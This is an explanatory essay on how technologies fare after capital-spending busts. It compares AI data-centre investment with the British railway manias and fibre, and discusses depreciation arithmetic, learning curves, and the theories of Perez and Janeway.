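# Capital-spending busts and what happens to the technology afterwards, from railways and fibre to AI

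## What a spending bust can and cannot stop

Investment booms in new technologies have often ended in a collapse of spending. Investors poured money into British railways in the 1840s and into fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Both times spending then fell sharply, but the technology kept spreading. Since 2023, investors have been putting money into data centres for artificial intelligence (AI). Whether AI would also carry on through a collapse depends on what falls in a bust and which parts of the technology's progress need new money.

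Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money spent in a period on long-lived assets such as track, cable, buildings and chips. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, defines it as spending to acquire, add to or improve property, plant and equipment. The Bureau's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019) describes a related measure that it tracks for the whole economy, covering both additions to the stock of assets and replacements within it. Equipment loses value (depreciates) as it wears out or something better comes along, so a company needs some capex just to maintain its existing capacity. A capex bust is a large fall in actual capital expenditure after a boom.

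### Share prices, lending and spending

People use the word "crash" for three different events, and only one of them is a capex bust.

The most visible kind of bust is a fall in share prices. In November 2026 the Nasdaq index fell 10 percent in a week, as Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, only weeks after the biggest builders of data centres had announced record capex. A share price is what investors will pay for a claim on future profits, and it can drop by half without any company cancelling construction. High valuations also don't always come with heavy construction. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who studies past technology bubbles, points out in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that the dot-com companies had giant valuations but built little beyond some warehouses, and nothing on the scale of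 today's data centres. When their shares collapsed, there was not much construction to stop. There was much more at the telecom companies, which were digging up roads to lay cable.

A fall in lending is a separate event, and it hurts only those who need to borrow. Large technology firms did not need to until recently. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), describes how these firms used to pay for investment out of operating cash flow and are now turning to debt. The usual measure of this change is free cash flow, which Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, defines as the cash a company's operations generate minus its cash capex. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the combined twelve-month total for Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft had fallen to about $62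 billion by the third quarter of 2026, down 70 percent in a year. Neoclouds, newer companies that rent out AI chips, often used debt to buy those chips from the start.

Much of the borrowing does not appear on the technology companies' own balance sheets. A cloud company signs a long contract to use another company's data centre, and that company borrows against the promised payments. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the bank counted more than $4 trillion of such off-balance-sheet commitments at eight technology firms by mid-2026. The total covers promises to pay over many years rather than current debt, but it shows how much planned building now depends on lenders' confidence.

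Lenders and shareholders can also hold quite different opinions of the same industry, so one group could change its mind without the other. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds (non-bank lenders that negotiate loans directly) charged AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark interest rate, against 6.1 points for other borrowers. This suggests that lenders regarded AI as an ordinary risk while share prices implied extraordinary profits.

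Spending itself is likely to fall last, because companies commit themselves years ahead. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. A lower forecast does not by itself amount to a bust. In October Microsoft cut its expected spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, but the four firms' combined capex for the quarter just ended was 22 percent higher than in the quarter before.

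All three can happen together. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned in April that lower expectations of AI profits could bring both a decline in investment and an abrupt correction in financial markets. By October the IMF had developed this into a scenario in which US investment falls, share prices plunge and global growth in 2028 is as much as 1.3 percentage points lower, according to 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The IMF stressed that this was not a forecast.

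Leasing makes a real fall in spending harder to spot. When a cloud company leases a data centre instead of building one, it replaces upfront capex with years of operating expenses, as the BIS explains. Meta, for example, owns 20 percent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Most of that construction will never appear in Meta's capex. A drop in cloud companies' reported capex might therefore mean only that they had switched to leasing. A real collapse in building could also begin among landlords and their lenders while the cloud companies' reported capex still looked strong.

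### Four meanings of "the trend"

The common claim that "the technology kept improving after the crash" can refer to at least four things. The frontier trend is the improvement in the best performance anyone achieves, such as the top speed of a locomotive or the hardest task an AI model can finish. The price trend is the fall in the cost of a fixed amount of performance. Installed capacity is the equipment in place and able to work, whoever owns it. Use is how much people do with that equipment.

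A technology's capacity and use can survive a collapse in share prices and construction, as they did after the British railway mania of the 1840s. As the economist Krugman (2025) recounts in *Technology Bubbles*, the enthusiasts were right about the technology, but railway shares lost most of their value and plunging capital spending helped push the country into recession. Odlyzko says that hardly any of the new lines fell idle, because revenue covered their running expenses even though shareholders had done terribly.

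Installed capacity can keep growing through a bust, as long as owners buy more than they retire. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit, and that the world's stock tripled during that year. Roughly 13 million of the 20 million were therefore less than a year old. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so if buyers had then halved their spending, they would still have added almost 9 million the next year. The stock would have grown by over 40 percent, leaving retirements aside. That is much slower than tripling, however, and a developer whose next model required three times the computing power would have had to wait or take capacity from someone else.

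The price trend is the hardest of the four to predict. Owners with idle equipment may cut their prices just as manufacturers have less money to develop the next generation of the technology.

### What the AI money buys

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the largest of the cloud companies known as hyperscalers, account for most of the headline figures. They spent over $416 billion on capex in 2025, up from $251 billion the year before, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Their guidance for 2026, as of late October, adds up to $720–740 billion. The analyst firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese firms, puts the 2026 total at $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

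These totals only approximate AI spending. They cover whole companies, so Amazon's includes delivery trucks and warehouses, and they leave out most leased buildings. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars*, some companies also count finance leases (in effect, equipment bought on credit) in the capex they announce, while others do not. None of this changes the general picture that spending rose by about two thirds in 2025 and by nearly three quarters in 2026.

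A rule of thumb in the BIS bulletin is that computing equipment makes up three quarters of the cost of a new data centre and the building makes up the rest. The building also needs cooling systems, grid connections and sometimes whole power stations. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of Alphabet's capital spending went on servers and networking equipment, which the company gives a useful life of six years, and 35 percent went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Anyone who took over these assets after a bust would get a long-lived building and power supply, with much shorter-lived equipment inside.

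AI developers want this equipment for its computing power, which the industry calls compute. They need it to train new models, to test which training methods are worth using at full scale, and to run finished models for users. Epoch AI reports that the data centres OpenAI rents for these purposes drew 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier.

The companies that pay for data centres are only partly the same as those that develop the best models. Five hyperscalers (the four above and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. The five best-equipped developers of frontier models, including the laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the compute in operation at the time. The rest went to uses such as smaller developers'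 work, image generation and the systems that choose what appears in a social media feed. A cut in construction would therefore not necessarily mean an equal cut for the leading laboratories, which could try to take a larger share of the compute that already exists. This year, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI.

### Four answers

Commentators give four main answers to the question of what a bust would do to AI. They disagree partly because they have different trends in mind.

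One view is that a bust mainly transfers assets, and the technology carries on under new owners. Croucher, an editor at Newsweek, argues that what is bad for AI's investors is not necessarily bad for AI, and cites the telecom boom, where demand eventually caught up with the networks, although many of the companies that built them failed. Transformer, a publication about AI, adds that companies with plenty of money and strong convictions could buy computing power for a small fraction of its original price, and perhaps speed up their own research.

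Others expect capability growth to slow sharply, because spending drives it. Epoch AI holds a moderate version of this position and applies it to any levelling-off of investment, whether or not a crash causes it. It calls the scaling of compute the key physical trend behind frontier progress. For a few years the top laboratories can outgrow the rest of the industry by taking a bigger share of the world's chips, but after that, quadrupling their compute every year would require global capex to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI does not predict a "wall", because flat spending would still add to the stock of compute for years, and companies can keep training new models even with a fixed amount. Transformer argues that a crash that scared off conventional investors would probably delay artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most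 kinds of work), since almost no existing forecasts allow for a fall in investment.

Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, doubts that a bust would leave much worth inheriting. He told Transformer that AI data centres may have a shelf life of only three to five years. Their specialised chips are excellent at mathematics but poor at most other work, such as storage, and many of the sites are in remote places with cheap land and electricity. Carlota Perez of University College London, who studies technological revolutions, objects to calling the data centres "infrastructure". In her view, they are production capacity, closer to very expensive steel plants than to railways and canals, which opened up markets for everyone else's goods.

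The last answer is that no deep bust is coming, because the largest firms can keep spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that the company expected to spend meaningfully more in 2027, and said, "We can fund this plan." Slok (2026) argues in *AI and Financial Stability* that strong and diversified cash flows support the hyperscalers' bonds, while pension funds and insurers supply money that they do not need back for decades. Slok works for Apollo Global Management, an investment firm with an interest in the outcome. Slok accepts that AI shares and AI-linked debt could both lose value if the technology disappoints, but expects any correction to be slower and more orderly than earlier ones in the technology sector.

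## Theories of why a technology outlives its investors, or does not

A technology can survive the ruin of its investors partly because capital spending is an annual flow, while installed capacity is a stock built up over many years. When spending falls, less new equipment is added, but the existing equipment remains. Whether new equipment also keeps getting cheaper is a separate question.

### Spending is a flow, capacity is a stock

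A simple rule gives the growth of the stock over a year:

growth of the stock = (new investment ÷ stock) − depreciation rate

The stock is the equipment in place at the start of the year, and the depreciation rate is the share of it that wears out or goes out of use during the year.

Suppose an industry starts the year with 100 units of equipment, loses a sixth of them and still ends with 200. It must have bought about 117 units, 100 to grow and 17 to replace its losses. If it then halves its spending and prices stay the same, it buys about 58 units the next year and loses about 33, again a sixth of its stock. The stock still grows by 25 units, or 12.5 percent. It would shrink only if the industry cut spending by more than about 71 percent, because purchases would then fall below the 33 units lost.

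Longer-lived assets need less new investment to maintain. A stock that grows from 100 to 120 units in a year while losing 2 percent to wear requires 22 units of investment. If investment then halves to 11 units, it still far exceeds the 2.4 units that wear out the next year, so the stock grows by about 7 percent.

These inputs are illustrative. A loss of a sixth a year roughly fits equipment that lasts six years, and 2 percent a year fits assets that last half a century. Many real investments combine short-lived and long-lived assets. Transformer notes that optical fibre has a much shorter life than a railway, but that much of the cost of a cable goes on digging and laying ducts, which last for decades and let the owner replace the fibre cheaply.

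Fast growth before a bust helps protect an industry's stock of equipment, because most of the spending in a boom goes on expansion and only a little on replacement. If an industry that also lost a sixth of its equipment each year had been growing by only 2 percent, halving its spending would shrink its stock by 7 or 8 percent in the first year.

The protection fades if spending stays low. In the example of the stock that had doubled, growth slows from 12.5 percent in the first year to about 9 percent in the second and 7 percent in the third. The stock eventually levels off at 350 units, where purchases just cover losses. If prices fell so that each dollar bought 30 percent more performance than the year before, as has historically happened with AI chips, first-year growth would be about 21 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

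The rule does not depend on who owns the equipment or what they paid for it. Someone who takes over a bankrupt company's assets cannot undo the spending that built them, and has reason to keep them running as long as revenue covers the running costs, as it did on Britain's railways. If revenue does not cover those costs, the new owner shuts the equipment down, and the depreciation rate jumps during the bust.

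### Progress with time and progress with output

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the unit cost of a given model of aeroplane falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, doubles. Economists now apply this learning curve, or Wright's law, to many products. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses it to estimate the cost of fusion plants, in the form Y = aXᵇ, where Y is the average unit cost, X is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number. The percentage fall per doubling, known as the learning rate, is 1 − 2ᵇ. For a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about −0.32.

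Under a rival rule, costs fall by a certain percentage each year, however much anyone produces. Researchers call this a generalised Moore's law because computer chips are the best-known case.

The two rules make very different predictions about a bust, because when companies cut capital spending, equipment makers produce less. Suppose an industry has made 100 machines, 50 of them in the past year, and has a 20 percent learning rate, so that unit cost falls by 20 percent each time cumulative output doubles. Reaching 200 machines this year would therefore cut the cost by 20 percent. If a bust halves annual output to 25 machines, cumulative output reaches only 125 this year and the cost falls by about 7 percent. At that pace the industry needs four years to reach 200 machines and the full 20 percent reduction. If the cost instead fell by 20 percent a year regardless of output, the machines would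 be 59 percent cheaper after the same four years.

It is hard to tell from past data which rule is right, because output usually grows over time. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested the rules on cost and output data for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, covering periods of 10 to 39 years. It fitted each rule to the data up to a past date and compared the rule's predictions with later costs. Wright's law predicted best, with Moore's law close behind.

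Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. If cumulative output doubles every three years and costs fall 20 percent over the same period, a rule that ties costs to time gives the same forecast as one that ties them to cumulative output. Telling the two rules apart requires industries whose output departs from steady growth, and the study did not have enough of them.

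They also tested the economist Goddard's proposal that cost depends on the current year's output, through economies of scale. Under this rule, a bust would make costs rise again, because a factory running at half speed would lose part of its advantage. The rule forecast worse over short periods, though not dramatically. The test was a weak one for busts, because annual output rarely fell much in the data.

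Even an erratic industry may not help distinguish Wright's law from a time trend. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) showed mathematically that adding up past output smooths its swings. For black-and-white televisions, one of their 51 technologies, the growth rate of annual output was about four times as variable as that of cumulative output. Wright's law again forecast only slightly better than a time trend.

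Even if a technology's costs tend to fall steadily over time, a bust could do lasting damage. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as a steady average decline with random shocks. In this kind of model, an industry that falls behind resumes its usual rate of progress from a worse starting point, so it does not automatically catch up.

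Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) carried out a better test in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, using American arms production in the Second World War. Orders depended mainly on needs at the front and much less on price, and they rose steeply before levelling off and falling. Ford began building its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut back sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per vehicle kept falling more or less throughout.

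Across ships, aircraft, vehicles and hundreds of other military products, they attributed the fall in costs about equally to experience and to the passage of time. The share due to time was a third in the labour data, 60 percent in the unit costs of more than 500 products, and a little over half in contract prices. Their simplest calculation from the labour data gave a learning rate of 20 percent, the same as Wright's original figure. Their preferred version, which also allows for a time trend, implies about 14 percent. After they accounted for experience and time, the current month's output made almost no difference to costs, which is evidence against Goddard's rule.

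With an even split, the industry's machines in the earlier example would be about 43 percent cheaper four years after output halved, compared with 20 percent under Wright's law alone and 59 percent under the time trend alone.

The wartime result may not apply to a financial bust, because the factories were mostly mass-producing fixed designs and government research spending was growing fast at the time. One exception to the pattern was the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber, where the economist Mishina found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed. Lafond and colleagues report that this did not hold across their wider data, but the Boeing case shows that a cutback can halt progress at an individual plant.

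### Perez: installation, crash and deployment

Finance is central to Carlota Perez's theory, whereas learning curves leave it out. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) divides each technological revolution into two long periods with a crash between them. During the installation period, investors who have run out of good opportunities in older industries invest heavily in new ones. They build far more than anyone can yet use at a profit, share prices stop reflecting earnings, and a crash follows. In the deployment period, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy, and producers take over from financiers in deciding where to invest. Once the technology's potential for growth runs low, investors start looking for the next revolution.

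Overinvestment serves a purpose in Perez's account. A railway or telephone network is most useful when complete, but its early sections may not pay. She told Transformer that bubbles attract enough investment to complete a network before anyone can use it profitably. This is one reason she objects to calling AI data centres infrastructure.

Perez puts a turning point, often a recession, between a crash and deployment. How long it lasts depends on whether governments find policies and regulations that widen the market for the new technology. If they don't, the equipment may be in place for years before most of the economy gains much from it.

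Perez's theory descends from the work of Nikolai Kondratiev, who in the 1920s looked for waves of about half a century in prices and production. Critics usually accept that major innovations come in clusters, but doubt that the clusters arrive at even roughly regular intervals. Perez has since dropped Kondratiev's waves in favour of what she calls "great surges" of development. An essay published by OpenMind defends the wider school by arguing that its early members were wrong to rely on aggregate statistics and should have looked for structural change in the economy. This defence is reasonable, but it removes the most obvious way to prove the theory wrong.

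The cases are few, and researchers have to decide what counts as one. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) surveys the literature on which technological revolutions there have been and how many. Dating the crash also takes judgement. *Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) treats the dot-com crash and the credit bust later that decade as two stages of a single event, equivalent to the crash of 1929. That may be good history, but a theory that allows for one crash or two, and for a turning point of any length, cannot give much guidance on what will happen in the few years after a particular bust. The theory is also mainly about how widely people use a technology, so the technical frontier could stall during deployment without contradicting it.

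### Janeway: productive bubbles

In *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy*, William Janeway, a Cambridge economist with a long career in venture finance, argues that careful investors would not pay for something whose value nobody can know in advance. Innovation therefore needs money from people who are not closely concerned with economic return. Governments have paid for the research, as very profitable corporations once did through their laboratories. Speculators have often paid for the networks because they hoped to sell their shares at a higher price, whether or not the project ever made money.

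In *Productive Bubbles*, Janeway calls a bubble productive when speculators invest in a technology that can transform the whole economy. Much of their money is wasted, which he regards as unavoidable. He describes the dot-com boom as a series of commercial experiments in which investors could not tell Amazon from Pets.com until the easy money had gone. The bust ruins many of the companies but leaves behind the network and some knowledge of which businesses work.

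How investors finance a boom affects how much harm it does. If they mostly buy shares with their own money, they bear the losses themselves. If they borrow, and the core of the banking system is exposed, a bust can cut off credit to companies unrelated to the technology. Janeway (2025) contrasts this with the technology bubble of the late 1990s, when speculation was mostly in shares, with some in junk bonds, and the economic damage was modest. He would let speculation without much borrowing run its course, because a government that suppresses it might also discourage investors from funding the next useful network.

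In his view, new technologies need government support as well as speculators. Parliament gave the British railway companies the power to buy land compulsorily. The US Defense Department paid for early research on semiconductors and then became the industry's first large customer, which helped suppliers gain production experience and lower their costs before private investors were ready to take over. A government can also keep the wider economy going when the bubble bursts.

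*Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, by the economist Brad DeLong, gives two further reasons why a network that loses money might still be worth building. The builder of a fibre network earns only subscription fees, although the network also makes businesses across the city more productive. Shared enthusiasm can also solve a coordination problem. Power stations are a poor investment without electrical appliances, which are useless without power stations, but in a boom people build both at once. DeLong nevertheless considers Janeway's account of AI greatly oversimplified. One of his objections is that the dominant technology companies are spending enormous sums to defend their existing profits, which is different from ordinary speculation.

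People can usually identify a productive bubble only afterwards. Janeway concedes that bubbles are hard to judge while they are under way, and that an innovation's long-term benefit may not be obvious at first. Investors see the same losses on a network that will prove useful as on one that will not. A network's survival also does not prove that the bubble was necessary, since slower construction might have produced much the same network with fewer duplicate lines.

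Janeway (2025) allows that some booms may leave nothing useful behind. He suggests that an early end to the AI boom might do less harm than a late one, because it could keep some data centres from becoming stranded assets, like the unused railway tracks and dark fibre (cable that carries no traffic) of earlier bubbles. It could also prevent a wave of risky borrowing. He thinks a productive bubble will most likely emerge only years after the present speculation has cooled.

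### What a bust can damage

A bust hits equipment makers harder than equipment users. In the first example above, the stock of equipment grew by 12.5 percent after spending halved, but the manufacturers lost half their sales. A manufacturer that spends a fixed share of sales on research would halve its research too. Customers might not notice for several years, until the next generation of equipment arrived late. Meanwhile, bankrupt owners may sell nearly new machines at a discount, which helps buyers but takes more sales from the manufacturers.

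Companies can cut research even before sales fall, because they base research decisions on expected sales. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied a large chemicals producer and found that costs followed experience most closely in products that had their own research projects. The wartime study by Lafond and colleagues summarises their explanation, which is that a company's past output affects what it expects to gain from research. A company that has sold a lot of a product expects to sell more, so it has a reason to look for a cheaper way to make it. In a bust, those expectations can collapse within weeks while cumulative output cannot fall, so a learning curve fitted to the boom years would predict too much progress.

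A bust can also weaken the time trend, which in a statistical model stands for everything the researchers could not measure separately, including research budgets and better machinery. Bahk and Gort studied new plants and found that the effect of time disappeared once they accounted for the age of the equipment. This suggests that improvements shared by a whole industry are built into new machines. If so, a factory that stops buying machines also stops getting most of the benefit of other people's progress.

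Research is safest when its funder does not depend on the financial markets. Janeway argues that a company with enough cash from its own customers can keep investing when outside funding disappears. But a company can lose that cash too. The great American corporate laboratories were funded from their parent companies' profits, and those companies eventually lost their dominant positions to competition or deregulation. By then the US government was funding science directly, for defence and health.

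A supplier with good products can still fail if a customer goes bankrupt and leaves it unable to pay its own bills. Transformer describes this danger in AI, where many companies are now one another's customers, lenders or shareholders. If a failed supplier was the only maker of a component, companies that still have money to spend may have to wait for a replacement.

A team's skill is also a kind of stock, which grows with practice and shrinks as people leave or forget. Lafond and colleagues modelled this in the wartime data by assuming that a fraction of past experience disappears each month, much as equipment depreciates. Forgetting can push costs back up. If the industry with 100 machines' worth of experience lost 30 percent of it in a year and made only 25 more machines, its experience would fall to 95 and its costs would rise by nearly 2 percent. Allowing for forgetting barely improved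 the model's fit to the wartime data, but those data cover only a few years and factories that mostly stayed open.

How much an industry loses when a team breaks up depends on who else knows how to do the work. In wartime shipbuilding, the rate of improvement varied more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that much of the skill belonged to particular organisations. Another study found that shipyards learned only a little from each other. Makers of memory chips, by contrast, learned a great deal from their competitors, including foreign ones, so the failure of one chipmaker would destroy less knowledge.

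Layoffs can help a technology if its specialists soon find other work in the field. After the dot-com crash, according to Transformer, new companies could hire skilled developers for less than during the boom. But if the whole industry stops hiring, laid-off specialists may leave for good. Janeway, drawing on Keynes, warns that unused skills atrophy and idle machines rust.

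## The British railway manias and their aftermath

Britain had three railway manias in about thirty years, so we can follow one technology through several busts in the same country. Each time, share prices crashed and the network kept growing. Investors did well out of the mania of the 1830s but very badly out of the much larger one of the 1840s.

### Three manias in one country

Odlyzko argues in *This time is different* (2010) that the earliest mania, in the 1830s, proved a good investment in the end. Railway shares soared in 1835 and 1836 and then crashed. Companies kept building through financial panics and a deep depression, and their spending peaked at about 2 percent of GDP a year in 1838 and 1839. For a long time this looked like a mistake. By January 1840, shareholders in a large group of companies, excluding the three with the best routes, had paid in £18 million for shares with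 a market value of £14.9 million. But the lines filled with traffic, and by July 1847 dividends on 52 established railways had reached 7.3 percent of the capital paid in, compared with about 3 percent on government bonds.

This success encouraged investors to try again on a much larger scale in the 1840s. Most of them lost heavily, and by the 1860s they avoided ordinary railway shares. Odlyzko (2024), in *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation*, writes of that decade: "Everybody wanted railways. Nobody wanted to invest in railways." Contractors and financiers therefore raised money in ways that most investors did not notice. One was to have companies issue "Lloyd's bonds", which were in principle IOUs to contractors for finished work and fell outside the capital that Parliament had authorised.

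Railway spending peaked in 1865 at about £30 million, a little over 3 percent of GDP, according to official figures, which miss some of this hidden finance. Overend, Gurney and Company, one of the country's largest financial firms, failed in May 1866. Railway shares crashed again in 1867, when investors learned how much the big companies had spent on unprofitable branches. The industry as a whole coped fairly well, because the new lines were a smaller addition to a larger network and the economy was growing.

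| | 1830s | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of spending | 1838–39 | 1847 | 1865 |
| Share of GDP at the peak | about 2% a year | 7.3% | a little over 3% |
| Miles of railway | 400 (1836) to 2,000 (1843) | 2,000 (1843) to 7,300 (1852) | 10,400 (1860) to 15,500 (1870) |
| Investors' return | Dividends of 7.3% by 1847 | Dividends of 2.7% by the end of 1850 | 4.0% on all railway capital in 1867, 4.8% in 1872 |
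| What followed | A much bigger mania | Slower building through the 1850s | Compulsory standard accounts for railways |

### The 1840s: spending peaked after the crash

Parliament had to approve each line, because a railway company needed legal power to make landowners sell. When the boom began, Britain and Ireland had about 2,000 miles of railway. Parliament authorised 805 more in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and a record 4,538 in 1846. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) uses an index of railway shares that had already peaked in July 1845 and had fallen 64 percent by October 1849. Authorisations dropped to 1,354 miles in 1847 and to 8 miles in 1850.

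Railway construction spending more than tripled between 1845 and 1847, while share prices were falling. It peaked two years after share prices and a year after authorisations. At its peak it was 7.3 percent of GDP, though other estimates of GDP make this slightly lower. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, put it at 6.7 percent.

| Year | Spending (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue per mile (£) |
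|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 1,918 |
| 1851 | 9.9 | 1.8% | 6,890 | 2,090 |
| 1852 | 9.7 | 1.7% | 7,336 | 2,045 |

The delay came partly from the way companies raised money. As Odlyzko explains, someone who took a £50 share might pay £2 at first and then receive "calls" for another £3 or £5 every few months as the work went on. Anyone who later bought the share took over this liability, so the payments were still due if the price fell. Some owners in the 1830s paid other people to take their shares.

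Shareholders also had a reason to finish lines they had started, since a completed line would earn something even if it never repaid its cost, and an abandoned embankment would earn nothing. Odlyzko uses this to explain why spending was high in 1850, when hardly any shareholders were still enthusiastic. Even a financial panic in the autumn of 1847, which eased once the government let the Bank of England exceed its legal limits on supplying money, had little effect on railway building.

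Railway spending fell by 78 percent between 1847 and 1852. Companies also gave up many of their plans. Parliament had authorised about 9,800 miles between 1844 and 1848, but the network grew by only about 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852. Mileage kept growing after the crash because track lasts and companies were still adding to it, but annual growth slowed from 35 percent in 1848 to 4 percent in 1851.

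### Why the lines stayed open

Nearly all the new lines earned enough to cover their running costs, and revenue averaged about twice those costs. Odlyzko describes an extreme case, the Carmarthen and Cardigan Railway, a 20-mile Welsh line from the 1860s mania. It had issued about £766,000 of shares and debt. In one half-year around 1870 it took £7,605 and spent £5,585 on running costs, which left far too little to pay a normal return. The company never became solvent, but it kept operating independently until 1882.

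The law also helped keep the railways running. Parliament let companies take private land only because it expected a lasting public service in return. Courts in the 1860s confirmed that lenders to an insolvent railway could claim the cash left after running costs but could not seize the railway, so they could not sell its rails for scrap. They could not even make the company sell its spare land.

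Traffic then grew faster than almost anyone expected. Railway planners of the 1840s generally assumed that business on a new line would grow for a year or two and then level off. In 1849 *The Times* predicted that traffic would nearly double by 1875, and Robert Lucas Nash, a pioneer of financial analysis, dismissed the forecast as "visionary". Railway revenue had doubled by 1857 (Odlyzko 2016, *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*).

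### Why investors still lost

Odlyzko traces the losses of the 1840s to several compounding errors. Construction cost about 50 percent more than planned. Running costs took about half of revenue, not the 40 percent companies had expected, and revenue was 30 to 40 percent too low.

An example shows how these errors combined. Suppose a company planned to spend £100 on a line and make a 7 percent profit, which was typical of official projections. With running costs at 40 percent of revenue, it needed revenue of £11.67 a year. It would actually have spent £150, taken about £7.60 a year and kept half of that, a return of about 2.5 percent. Campbell and Turner found a similar fall in actual dividends, from 7.0 percent of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7 percent by the end of 1850.

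Figures in Odlyzko's paper on Casson give no sign of the falling unit costs that a learning curve would predict, although promoters had said that experience would make the new lines much cheaper. Existing railways had cost about £35,000 a mile, while the lines that Parliament approved in 1845 were supposed to cost about £16,000. By the paper's figures, the industry's invested capital rose by £192 million between 1844 and 1853 and its network by about 4,650 miles, which is roughly £41,000 for each new mile. Some of that money must have gone on improving older lines, so the figure is not a pure construction cost.

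The revenue forecasts failed partly because planners wrongly expected railways to carry people mainly between big cities. The Manchester and Leeds Railway's business plan implied an average journey of 31 miles, but the actual average in early 1843 was 14. New lines also ran through less populated areas. Among companies that existed before the mania, the average population served per mile of railway fell from 11,761 in 1843 to 7,013 in 1850, according to Campbell and Turner.

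Competition made matters worse. In 1843, 67 percent of the stretches of line that Campbell and Turner examined served passengers on some routes who had no other way to travel by rail. By 1850, only 18 percent of the same stretches did. Shares in the York and North Midland Railway, some of them owned by the novelist Charlotte Brontë, had once traded at £120 but stood at £20 in late 1849. By one estimate, the company's lines from before the mania returned 10.1 percent on equity in 1850, while its lines from the mania lost money.

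Odlyzko calculates that to meet shareholders' hopes, British railways needed revenue of about £60 million a year by the early 1850s, ten times what they took in 1845. Their revenue in 1852 was £15 million. Any investor could have seen the problem by adding up the whole industry's plans, but each company had looked mainly at its own route, and hardly anyone asked whether the country could support all of them.

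### What kept improving

Mileage and revenue are the best-recorded measures, with yearly government figures from 1843. Total revenue rose from £6.1 million in 1845 to £12.7 million in 1850 and £26.4 million in 1860. Use of the railways therefore kept growing through the bust, although revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter between 1845 and 1848 because the network grew faster than revenue.

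Passenger fares fell as well. Campbell and Turner report that passenger numbers grew by 180 percent during the 1840s expansion while revenue from passengers grew by 109 percent, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less. Consumer prices were about a tenth lower in 1850 than in 1843, which explains some of the drop. Shorter journeys or a shift to cheaper classes could explain more, but average fares fell in every class. Competition between the new lines was probably one cause. Another was an Act of 1844, unrelated to the crash, that required companies to run at least one train a day at a penny a mile.

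Freight is harder to judge. Companies earned £2.2 million from goods in 1845 and £6.2 million in 1850, and from 1852 goods brought in more than passengers did. These totals do not show whether the charge for moving a ton of coal rose or fell.

The evidence on engineering performance is weaker still. Campbell and Turner cite the economic historian Tim Leunig's estimate that trains on major routes in 1850 averaged 22.7 miles an hour in a straight line between stations, or about 26 along the track, but one year's speed cannot show whether the crash slowed progress. Productivity measures mostly cover later decades. Crafts, Leunig and Mulatu, for example, found that returns on capital and productivity growth typically declined at the major companies before the First World War, often because of poor management in an industry with little competition. The favourable account of the railway mania therefore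 rests on how far the network spread and how many people used it. There is much less evidence on whether locomotives and track improved as fast after the crash as before.

### Who ended up with the railways

British railways changed hands mostly through mergers and leases, many of them before share prices hit their low. Almost no British railways went bankrupt before 1866. The average company founded before the mania ran 36 miles of line in 1843 and 153 miles in 1850. By 1850 the London and North Western, formed from several of the most important early companies, had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England.

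These mergers were often defensive. Campbell and Turner compare the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might have been better off if none had expanded, but each had to expand because its rivals would. They calculated that each established company would have faced more competition in 1850 than it actually did if it had stayed as it was in 1843 and others had built the new lines. Larger companies also earned higher returns on their capital in 1850, although only 17 companies had full profit figures for that year.

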